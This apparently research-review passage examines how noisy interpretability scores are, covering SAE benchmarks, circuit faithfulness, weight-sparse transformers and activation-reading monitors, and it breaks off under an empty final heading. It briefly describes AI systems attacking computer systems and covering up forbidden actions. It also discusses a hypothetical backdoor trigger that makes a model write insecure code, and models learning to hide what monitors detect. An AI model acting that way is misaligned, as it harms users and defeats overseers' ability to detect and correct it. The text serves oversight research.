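Estimating how noisy a score is takes only a few repeated measurements, while linking the score to audit results takes many audits. Some researchers would therefore start with the noise, and ask whether a rise in faithfulness from 0.85 to 0.88 helps auditors only after showing that the rise would appear again in a second experiment.

Distribution-based methods turn this idea into thresholds. They are easy to apply and popular because they need only the scores, not an anchor. *Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference* (Ousmen, Touraine and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 46 studies that set a minimal important difference (MID) for cancer-care questionnaires. Forty used a distribution-based rule, and 37 of those also used an anchor.

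### Rules based on the spread of scores

The simplest rule takes a fixed fraction of the standard deviation (SD) of patients' scores, usually before treatment:

threshold = k × SD, with k = 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5

The most common choice is 0.5 standard deviations (SD), which appears in 36 of the 40 studies, while 0.3 SD appears in 25 and 0.2 SD in 12.

Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich gave the half-SD rule some empirical support in 2003. They collected published MIDs for many questionnaires and diseases and found that most were close to half a standard deviation. They tentatively suggested that this is because people can distinguish only about seven levels of most things they judge, and one step on such a scale is roughly half a standard deviation. Both the finding and the explanation concern people judging their own health. There appears to be no similar finding for interpretability scores, so the rule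 lacks its main support when researchers apply it to circuits or sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

The rule's threshold also depends on the sample. Suppose five methods have faithfulness scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88. Their standard deviation is 0.032, so the threshold is half of that, or 0.016. If the researcher adds a poor method that scores 0.40, the threshold rises to 0.091, although nothing about the first five methods or their value to an auditor has changed.

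A second rule uses the standard error of measurement (SEM), which leaves out the real differences between patients and keeps only the error:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here r is the test-retest reliability, the correlation between two measurements of patients whose health has not changed. A perfectly repeatable questionnaire has r = 1 and no measurement error. Of the 40 studies, 31 reported the pre-treatment SEM as a possible MID. But a change of one SEM could easily be noise, because nearly half of patients with no real change would appear to change by more than that.

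The minimal detectable change is stricter:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM ≈ 2.77 × SEM

The √2 is there because a change is the difference between two measurements, and both contain error. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. A patient with no real change would therefore exceed this threshold 5% of the time.

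### The two families of methods in one cancer trial

*Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients* (Kawahara, Taira and colleagues, 2022) applied both families of methods to the same data, from 154 patients in a Japanese chemotherapy trial. The EORTC QLQ-C30 is a widely used quality-of-life questionnaire for people with cancer, with scales from 0 to 100. The anchors were the patients' own ratings of change and the doctors' ratings of how active the patients were.

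For global quality of life, the anchor-based MID was 9 points for an improvement within a group and −10 for a deterioration. Half a standard deviation (11.0 points) and the SEM (9.3 points) were both close to these values. The smaller fractions were not close, with 0.2 SD at 4.4 points, about half the anchor-based MID, and 0.3 SD at 6.6 points.

This agreement is limited evidence because Kawahara and colleagues accepted an anchor-based estimate only if it was at least 0.2 and less than 0.8 standard deviations, so it could not be very far from half a standard deviation. Distribution-based rules also give the same threshold for improvement and deterioration, while anchor-based estimates often differ between the two. On the social function scale, for example, the anchor-based MID was 9 points for improvement and 12 for deterioration.

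An SEM of 9.3 implies a minimal detectable change of 25.8 points, nearly three times the anchor-based MID. A patient who improves by 9 points may well feel better, but a doctor who sees only the two scores can't tell that improvement from noise. For the average of 100 patients, measurement error alone would produce a minimal detectable change of only 2.6 points, so a questionnaire that is too noisy for judging one patient can still be precise enough for comparing treatments.

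### A noise audit of sparse autoencoder scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind in interpretability. It examines the quality scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers use these scores to choose between designs that often differ in one small respect, and later work builds on the design that scores highest. If that design scored highest by chance, the later work rests on a choice that may be no better than the alternatives.

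Chanin ran each of six evaluations five times on one published SAE for the model Gemma-2-2b, using a different random seed each time. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as which examples it samples. The SAE was identical every time, so any variation in a score was noise from the evaluation. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single-run scores that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

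| Score | Average | SD over five seeds | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
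| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from only a few SAE features. The sae-probes version uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Autointerp tests whether a language model can use a written description of a feature to predict when it will be active. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers remove the features most closely tied to a misleading attribute and measure how much a biased classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing features damages the classifier for one concept without damaging those for related concepts. RAVEL tests whether researchers can use features to change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others.

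A gain of 0.03 would far exceed the noise on sae-probes but fall within it on one-feature sparse probing. On TPP with 50 features, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

These thresholds come from one SAE. Chanin repeated the test on three others and describes the standard deviations as varying up to about twofold, but the detailed results show a much wider range for SCR with 500 features. Its standard deviation was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small, so the minimum reliable difference would range from about 0.03 to 0.24.

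### Where the factor of 3.93 comes from

Each minimum reliable difference is about 3.93 times the standard deviation over the five seeds. The reasoning starts as it does for the minimal detectable change. If a score has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, the 95% threshold would be 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ.

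But Chanin had only an estimate of σ, called s, from five runs. Five runs don't pin down a standard deviation well, and the 95% confidence interval for σ goes from about 0.6s to 2.9s. The usual correction replaces the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails when there are few observations. With five runs, and therefore four degrees of freedom, 1.96 becomes 2.776:

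minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Averaging several runs shrinks the threshold. If a researcher evaluates each of two SAEs with S seeds and compares the averages, the formula becomes

minimum reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. Three seeds per SAE give 2.27s and five give 1.46s. (Chanin's paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its own formula.) For SCR with 500 features, the threshold falls from 0.086 with one seed to 0.050 with three and 0.032 with five, as long as s stays at 0.022.

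### Noise from training

Rerunning an evaluation shows how precisely it measures one SAE. To claim that a new design is better, a researcher also needs to know how much scores vary across seeds, because training the same design with another seed produces a different SAE.

To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, differing in a single setting, with three seeds each. Chanin evaluated the 12 SAEs at nine points during training and divided the variation in each score into three parts: differences between variants, between seeds, and between checkpoints. Only the differences between variants are the signal a researcher needs when choosing a design. In simulations of pure noise, these differences made up more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 20% as the threshold for a reliable signal.

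Only 7 of 34 scores met the requirement that a gain exceed measurement noise. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. For one-feature sparse probing, the variants accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seeds for 71%. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won with each of the three training seeds. This is weak evidence against those scores, because choosing winners at random would produce three different winners 38% of the time.

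There are two reasons for caution. Three seeds are very few for estimating a variance, and the four variants may be almost equally good, in which case a score that fails to separate them is accurate. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for every seed, so they differed in at least one respect, but nobody knows whether that difference would matter to an auditor. When Chanin compared four SAEs whose designs differed much more, the various scores gave the same ranking far more often.

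Image generation has the same problem. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines FID, a standard image-quality score where lower is better. For a typical model that scores about 15, the choice of training seed alone gives a 95% interval of ±0.38, while published methods routinely differ by 0.1.

### Which spread counts for a circuit

A circuit score can vary by chance with the choice of test prompts, the separate set of prompts used to find the circuit, and the training run that produced the model. Each source has its own spread, so the threshold a gain must exceed depends on which sources the researcher measures.

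Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much a circuit's faithfulness score varies with the choice of test prompts alone. They kept each circuit fixed, drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts, and compared the two scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and called the difference that only 5% of the pairs exceeded the noise floor. They tested three models on four tasks, each in several versions that differed in wording, difficulty or subject matter. Across 49 pairings of a task version with a model, the median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness, with a range of 1.3 to 21.9.

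Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also repeated the search for the circuit. They measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Multiplying their standard deviations by 2.77 gives thresholds roughly comparable with the noise floors. The table shows both sets of results for GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John.

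| What the researchers repeated | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test prompts, same circuit | Faithfulness | 3.1 to 9.6 points (median 5.9) |
| Circuit search on resampled prompts | Circuit error | 7.5 points |
| Circuit search on newly drawn datasets | Circuit error | 2.0 points |
| Circuit search on paraphrased prompts | Circuit error | 1.3 points |

The first row uses a different score, so it can't be compared exactly with the others. But the last three rows use the same score, model and task, and their largest threshold is almost six times their smallest. A gain of 3 points would count as real under two of these thresholds and as noise under the third. On Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, resampling the prompts gives a threshold of about 14 points.

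The noise floors of Rai and colleagues apply to two scores from separately drawn prompts. Researchers usually test two circuits on the same prompts, however, and this pairing can lower the threshold considerably, because a prompt that is hard for one circuit is often hard for the other. If the two circuits' scores on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.8, the median threshold falls from 5.9 points to 5.9 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 2.6. The 3-point gain from 0.85 to 0.88 would then just exceed it.

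A few odd prompts can also inflate the spread. Normalised faithfulness divides by the difference between the full model and the empty circuit, so the score can become enormous when that difference is near zero. In one case that Rai and colleagues excluded, this pushed the noise floor to about 122 points. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same effect in single prompts, including one where a circuit with 31 connections missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27 and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They conclude that such extreme values mostly come from the division and do not mean that the circuit is bad.

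### More prompts or more circuits

Testing one circuit on a huge number of prompts gives a score that is precise only for that circuit. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the same problem in computer networking, where students simulate a million packets in a single run and mistakenly treat them as a million independent observations.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that repeating the circuit search changes faithfulness with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a test on 200 prompts adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The threshold for comparing two methods is then

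2.77 × √(2² + 2²) ≈ 7.8 points

Testing each circuit on 20,000 prompts nearly eliminates the second error but lowers the threshold only to 5.6 points. Running each method's search five times and testing every circuit on a separate set of 200 prompts lowers it to 3.5 points, with one-twentieth as many test prompts.

Random controls also need to be repeated with different seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares the effect of ablating selected attention heads with the effect of ablating random ones. On Pythia 1B, the random control gave 36% with the single seed used at first, but eight further seeds averaged 8%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. A gain measured against the first seed would have been very different from one measured against the average of the other eight.

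### Matching the spread to the decision

The right spread covers whatever will change between the published comparison and the reader's own use of the method. A researcher who downloads a finished SAE needs to consider only the noise in its evaluation. Someone who trains a new SAE from a published design will get a different one, so variation across training seeds counts too. An auditor who applies a circuit method to a suspect model has to run the search again, perhaps on differently worded prompts, but can ignore how the results would vary if the developer retrained the model. A developer choosing a standard tool for future models needs to consider variation between models.

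*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on monitoring, compares probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, with language models that do the same job by reading text. The researchers trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the best, so the error bars for probes show how the result would vary with another 100 seeds. The language models gave the same answers every time, so their error bars show only the uncertainty from a limited test set.

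Wording matters especially in an audit, because nobody can list every way a user might phrase a request. Wu and colleagues found that a model often uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues give an example from a task where the model has to recall which item is in which box. A circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, a drop that resampling prompts about the first item would not have revealed.

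It also matters whether the auditor cares about the circuit's parts or only its effect. Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits from repeated searches as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. When they resampled the prompts, only one of their eight combinations of model and task reached it. But circuits with different parts can have nearly the same effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it less sycophantic. Its circuits from two samples of data had average overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but they reduced the unwanted behaviour by almost the same amount. That difference in parts could be acceptable to an auditor who wants to change the behaviour, but not to one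 who wants to report which components cause it.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the worse of two candidate circuits for the same task sometimes scores higher on faithfulness, even when both are the same size.

### A precise score can still measure the wrong thing

The standard criticism of distribution-based methods is that the amount of noise in a score doesn't show how large a gain must be to matter. For example, adding test prompts lowers the minimal detectable change of a faithfulness score without helping auditors.

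Chanin tested whether SAEBench scores track quality at all, using artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Each of the 35 SAEs trained on these activations had room for 4,096 features. Because the true features were known, Chanin could check directly how well each SAE's learned features matched them, then see whether the benchmark scores ranked the SAEs in the same order as this direct check. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

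Sparse probing with 16 features did fairly well, with scores that correlated with SAE quality at 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the type of concept. TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 features but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower at 500. Even with 10 features, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. More seeds would make the SCR ranking with 500 features more repeatable, but it would still be wrong.

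On the simplest concepts in sparse probing, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the SAEs' match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A large improvement in quality could therefore produce only a tiny gain in the score.

Results on artificial data may not carry over to real language models, and Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL this way because they need real text or a real model. But another of Chanin's experiments deliberately damaged a real SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each feature wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and autointerp at 0.790, because both depend only on when features are active. One of the RAVEL scores, which depends on changing the model through its features, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An auditor who only reads features might never notice this damage, but one who changes features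 to test a suspicion would get meaningless results from an SAE with excellent, highly repeatable scores.

### Noise as a floor

Defenders of noise-based thresholds can accept all of this. They argue that a gain that could easily be due to chance gives nobody a reason to switch tools, however valuable a real gain of that size would be. This is a sensible use of the minimal detectable change, and it doesn't require treating that change as an MID.

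The floor limits what a particular experiment can show, but researchers can lower it. Suppose an anchor-based study put the MID for SCR with 500 features at 0.05, a figure used here only for illustration. With a single seed, the minimum reliable difference is 0.086, so an experiment could easily miss a gain that matters. Using four seeds per SAE lowers it to 0.038. Researchers can therefore use an MID to decide how precise their measurements need to be, then estimate from the noise how many repetitions they need.

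Four seeds might still be too few. If the real difference equals the threshold, the observed gain will exceed the threshold in only about half of all experiments, because noise is as likely to lower the gain as to raise it. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, researchers need a threshold of about 70% of that difference, or 0.035 in this example. Showing that a gain is at least as large as the MID is harder still. With a threshold of 0.038, the observed gain would have to be about 0.088 for its 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above 0.05.

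The 5% error rate also applies to each comparison separately. Ten equally good methods give 45 pairwise comparisons, and about two of them would show a "reliable" difference by chance. A competition with many entries therefore needs a higher threshold than a test of two methods chosen in advance.

A strict floor can also block progress on SAEs, which Chanin points out depends on accumulating small improvements. Ten real gains of 0.005 add up to 0.05, but a researcher who dismissed each one as noise would never accumulate them. Better measurement is one way to lower the floor. The minimum reliable difference for one-feature probing is 0.035 with the original 5 datasets and 0.004 with sae-probes, which has 113 datasets and fits its classifiers more carefully.

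## The view that near-complete explanations matter in themselves

Some researchers value a more faithful explanation even if it has not yet changed the outcome of any audit. A wrong explanation may lead an auditor to stop investigating a question they would otherwise know was open. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) warns that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI, which can be dangerous. An explanation therefore has to be faithful before anyone can rely on it.

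On this view, a gain matters according to the share of unexplained computation it removes. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 leaves a residual of 0.15, the part of the model's performance that the circuit does not reproduce. Raising faithfulness to 0.88 removes a fifth of that residual. The same gain of 0.03 would remove three-fifths of the residual from a starting point of 0.95, and all of it from 0.97. No single minimal important difference (MID) could then apply to the whole scale, because the same gain would matter more near the top.

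### A rare behaviour in a small residual

Suppose a model has a hidden mechanism that makes it write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, which happens in 1 input in 10,000. At a million requests a day, the model writes insecure code for this reason about 100 times a day. Now suppose a circuit reproduces the model perfectly on all other inputs but misses this behaviour completely. If every input counts equally, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9999.

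At a faithfulness of 0.88, the residual is 0.12, which is 1,200 times the share that this mechanism accounts for. A rise from 0.85 to 0.88 could easily leave the mechanism unexplained. The rise explains a fifth of the old residual, and if that fifth were a random sample, it would have a 20% chance of including the mechanism. The real chance is probably lower, because methods for finding circuits usually favour components with a large effect on an average score, and a component that acts once in 10,000 inputs has almost no effect on that score.

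Scores based on the KL divergence give more weight to rare failures because they have no upper limit, but the difference is small here. If the model is certain of a token and the circuit gives that token a probability of one in a million, the divergence on that input is 13.8 nats. This adds only 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 inputs.

This arithmetic shows that a high average cannot rule out a rare mechanism, but it doesn't show that improving the score further will reveal one. Even a faithfulness of 0.999 leaves room for ten mechanisms like this one, so an increase from 0.85 to 0.88 gives little extra reassurance to an auditor worried about them.

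Changing the test may help more than raising average faithfulness. If the auditor suspects the phrase and puts it in half of the test prompts, the same circuit's faithfulness falls from 0.9999 to 0.5. An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect could search for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most. Wang and colleagues did a similar search for the components whose removal best showed that their circuit was incomplete.

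### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

One way to get closer to complete explanations is to train models that are easier to explain. In an ordinary dense language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others and the model can spread one concept over many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

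The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, by learning which nodes to keep and which to delete. A node is a very small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The search minimises

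task loss + λ · number of nodes kept

where λ sets the price of keeping a node. They aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues replace each deleted node's activation with its average over the pretraining data. This is a harder test than the one in the study of Mary and John, where the averages preserved the sentences' grammar. It also reveals parts of the circuit that swapping activations between two similar prompts would miss. In one task, for example, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping would never expose the part of the circuit that copies the name.

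At a similar pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. When Gao and colleagues ablated the circuit instead of the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

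Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This mechanism implies that the model will make mistakes on very long nested lists, because their length dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists, and the full model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a faithfulness score alone, because the researchers used the explanation to find an error outside the cases they had built it from.

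### What these circuits can guarantee

Gao and colleagues write that safety guarantees based on interpretability require a way to validate that explanations are faithful. They consider their circuits a substantial improvement for such small units but "by no means maximally faithful".

The standard they have in mind is causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If two activation values of a node have the same meaning under an explanation, exchanging them should not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it took on the training data should not affect performance either. The circuits meet the first requirement on only some tasks. Mean ablation tests a weaker form of the second, and in early experiments the full form was much harder to satisfy.

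They argue that the weaker test is still informative because freezing an important node should usually make the circuit perform worse, so the test is unlikely to overstate the circuit's quality. That seems reasonable for the tasks they chose. But the target was good task performance, which a circuit can achieve without reproducing the full model's outputs, including its mistakes. After pruning, they rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits to improve its calibration, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

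A circuit for one task also leaves many connections unexamined. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The description of the bracket circuit includes six channels with 283 connections and leaves out components with another 1,217. An auditor who wants to know how these components behave on all inputs would also have to account for the unexamined connections.

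The other obstacle is compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. They suggest training a sparse model to match an existing dense one on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. In an early experiment, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. Such an explanation might be nearly complete for the chosen inputs, but it wouldn't cover a rare trigger outside them.

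### When a smaller circuit is easier to check

Minimality matters on this view because someone has to check that the explanation is true. If a person or an AI agent can test each connection separately, a circuit 16 times smaller takes a sixteenth of the time to check. The saving is much larger if some connections can take over from others, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, because the checker then has to test combinations. A circuit with 144 connections has 10,296 pairs to test, compared with 36 pairs for a circuit with nine.

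However, the count is only comparable between circuits made of similar units. The circuit for Mary and John has 26 attention heads, but each head contains 64 channels, which gives 1,664 channels to explain. Gao and colleagues also simplified some circuits by hand, deleting a component that seemed redundant and rescaling another to compensate. They warn that this can hide unrelated computations that share the same nodes.

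A smaller circuit can be harder to describe. To explain a node fully, a researcher may have to say how strongly it is active as well as when. Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better under this restriction.

There is little evidence on checking time. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They did not time anyone on a larger circuit or measure how often people misread one, so their results cannot be used to convert a 16-fold reduction into hours saved or errors avoided. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They also expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be so large that people may need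 AI systems to make sense of them. An agent that can run thousands of tests might be able to handle a circuit that is too large for a person.

Minimality also conflicts with the aim of leaving nothing out. The search for good settings starts with λ, the penalty per node, at 0.0001. With that penalty, a node that matters on only 1 input in 10,000 stays in the circuit only if it lowers the loss on that input by more than 1. Raising the penalty to find smaller circuits removes more of these nodes. This makes the circuit easier to check but more likely to omit a rare mechanism.

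### Unexplained loss as lost compute

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers have also expressed the residual as lost training compute. A model running on an SAE's reconstructions performs like one trained with less compute. In OpenAI's 2024 paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, GPT-4 running on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features matched the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

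Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of its compute. Studying a circuit of SAE features requires several SAEs. Bushnaq complained that most papers hid the damage by reporting loss on a linear scale.

An invented scaling curve shows the effect. Suppose that

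loss = 1.7 + 0.8 · C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute and the original model has C = 1, for a loss of 2.5. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.7 recovers 97.5% of it if zero ablation gives 10.5, as in the earlier example. On this curve, a loss of 2.7 corresponds to only 23% of the original compute. Improving the SAE until the loss is 2.6 raises the share recovered by just 1.25 points, to 98.75%, but doubles the equivalent compute to 46%.

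The same increase in loss is also worse for a stronger model, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If a larger model on the same curve has a loss of 2.0 and an SAE raises it to 2.2, that loss matches the loss of a model trained with about 3% of the compute.

The conversion makes small gains near the top look as important as proponents of this view think they are, but it still measures how good predictions are on average. Bushnaq pointed out that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. The missing features could include a dangerous one that the model rarely uses.

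In reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao, first author on both OpenAI papers, preferred equivalent compute to the share of loss recovered. Neel Nanda used the plain change in loss because it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a model. In later work, Gao and colleagues compare circuit sizes at a fixed task loss, and SAEBench includes tests of what people can do with SAE features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how informative their text explanations are, and found that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. These measures are closer to what an auditor needs, but they don't give a single number for how much of the model's ability the explanation has lost.

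### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey gives several reasons why the Anthropic team moved away from complete explanation, which had proved difficult. One is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that only read text may therefore miss more, which makes the need for monitors that read activations more urgent.

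The team also has to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding the cause often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

The purpose of such an investigation is to find the cause of one action. An explanation that covers 10% of the model's computation and includes that cause is more useful than one that covers 97% and omits it, so the size of the residual is a poor guide to how much an improvement matters. The argument about the residual applies better when a developer wants to conclude that a model has no hidden aims. Lindsey does not think tools that translate activations into text are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Anthropic's change of priorities doesn't settle how much a developer can safely conclude from a partial explanation.

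Leo Gao had defended the pursuit of complete explanations a year earlier, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, soon after Google DeepMind's team turned to more practical work. Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values from a program, which gives incomplete and sometimes misleading information. Complete explanations would be more like a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. The difference would matter most when a model's behaviour fits two explanations equally well, such as honesty and scheming. Gao also argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and future models may be very different from current ones.

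The essay argues that researchers can get feedback when they aim for complete explanation. In one strict test, they replace a model's activations with activations predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. According to Leo Gao, all existing techniques score "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so the field uses weaker ones. On this view, a first score above zero on a strict test would matter more than a rise from 0.85 to 0.88 on a weak one. Researchers have little incentive to attempt stricter tests, because the results look less impressive.

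One commenter on the essay called full understanding unattainable, arguing that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter added that models' backup components make even less certain answers hard to get in practice, but still wanted this research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to future systems. Another supporter argued that using a partial method to correct models can teach them to hide what it detects, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Gao accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

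Research from late 2026 suggests that the bet may be more likely to succeed than many people thought. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that a model's own neurons are mostly understandable without an SAE. A preliminary audit at the company Goodfire examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. It estimated that about 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that short descriptions could predict when neurons are active.

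Even so, in a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained cases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights another Goodfire result, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. On the invented curve above, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would equal losing about 70% of the training compute.

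Neurons can be useful to an auditor long before anyone has explained them all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help find hidden behaviours in models. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers could have missed this, but finding it did not require a near-complete explanation.

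## The view that current scores cannot support a threshold

A minimal important difference (MID) makes sense only if a higher score usually means a better explanation. Some researchers have found cases where it does not. If faithfulness can rise from 0.85 to 0.88 while the circuit gets worse, it is too early to ask whether a gain of 0.03 matters. Running more seeds would not fix this, because it only reduces noise.

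### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng and colleagues tested this directly in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of same-size circuits found for the same task. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, using the KL divergence. Then, on 100 held-out prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model when everything outside the circuit was resampled. On one task, completing a range of years, they counted valid completions instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the held-out prompts.

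Four automatic search methods produced the circuits, each run with 30 seeds on four tasks in pretrained language models, including the one with Mary and John. When the faithfulness score also used resampling, the misranking rate ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep, to 24.4% for EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

These rates count pairs with equal held-out performance as not misranked. Leaving out these ties makes it easier to compare the score with guessing, which would misrank half of the remaining pairs. The third and last columns of the table come from the published counts for all four methods combined.

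| Ablation in the faithfulness score | Misranked, all pairs | Misranked, without ties | Median loss from following the score, misranked pairs | Pairs losing 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 21% | 0.67 points | 0.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 33% | 1.00 points | 2.6% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 49% | 1.67 points | 9.5% |

Choosing the more faithful circuit worked about as well as chance with zero ablation, but was right almost four times out of five with resampling. The rank correlation, which is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones, is about 0.57 for resampling, 0.35 for mean ablation and 0.02 for zero ablation. Clinical researchers commonly want a correlation above 0.3 before they use an anchor. They usually calculate it differently, and held-out agreement is not a safety outcome, but the comparison suggests that misranking rules out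 a threshold for some versions of faithfulness and not for others. A questionnaire can also rank two patients in the wrong order and still be useful for comparing treatments.

The comparison favours resampling because held-out performance was also measured with resampling. A researcher who thinks mean ablation is the better test could argue that resampling gave the wrong result for some of the "misranked" pairs. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the two measures differ in kind, because held-out agreement depends only on the chosen answer, which a tiny change can flip when two answers are almost equally likely.

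Changing the score does not solve the problem. Under resampling, faithfulness based on the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the same pairs, and a score based on probability differences misranked 17.6%.

### The size of the mistakes

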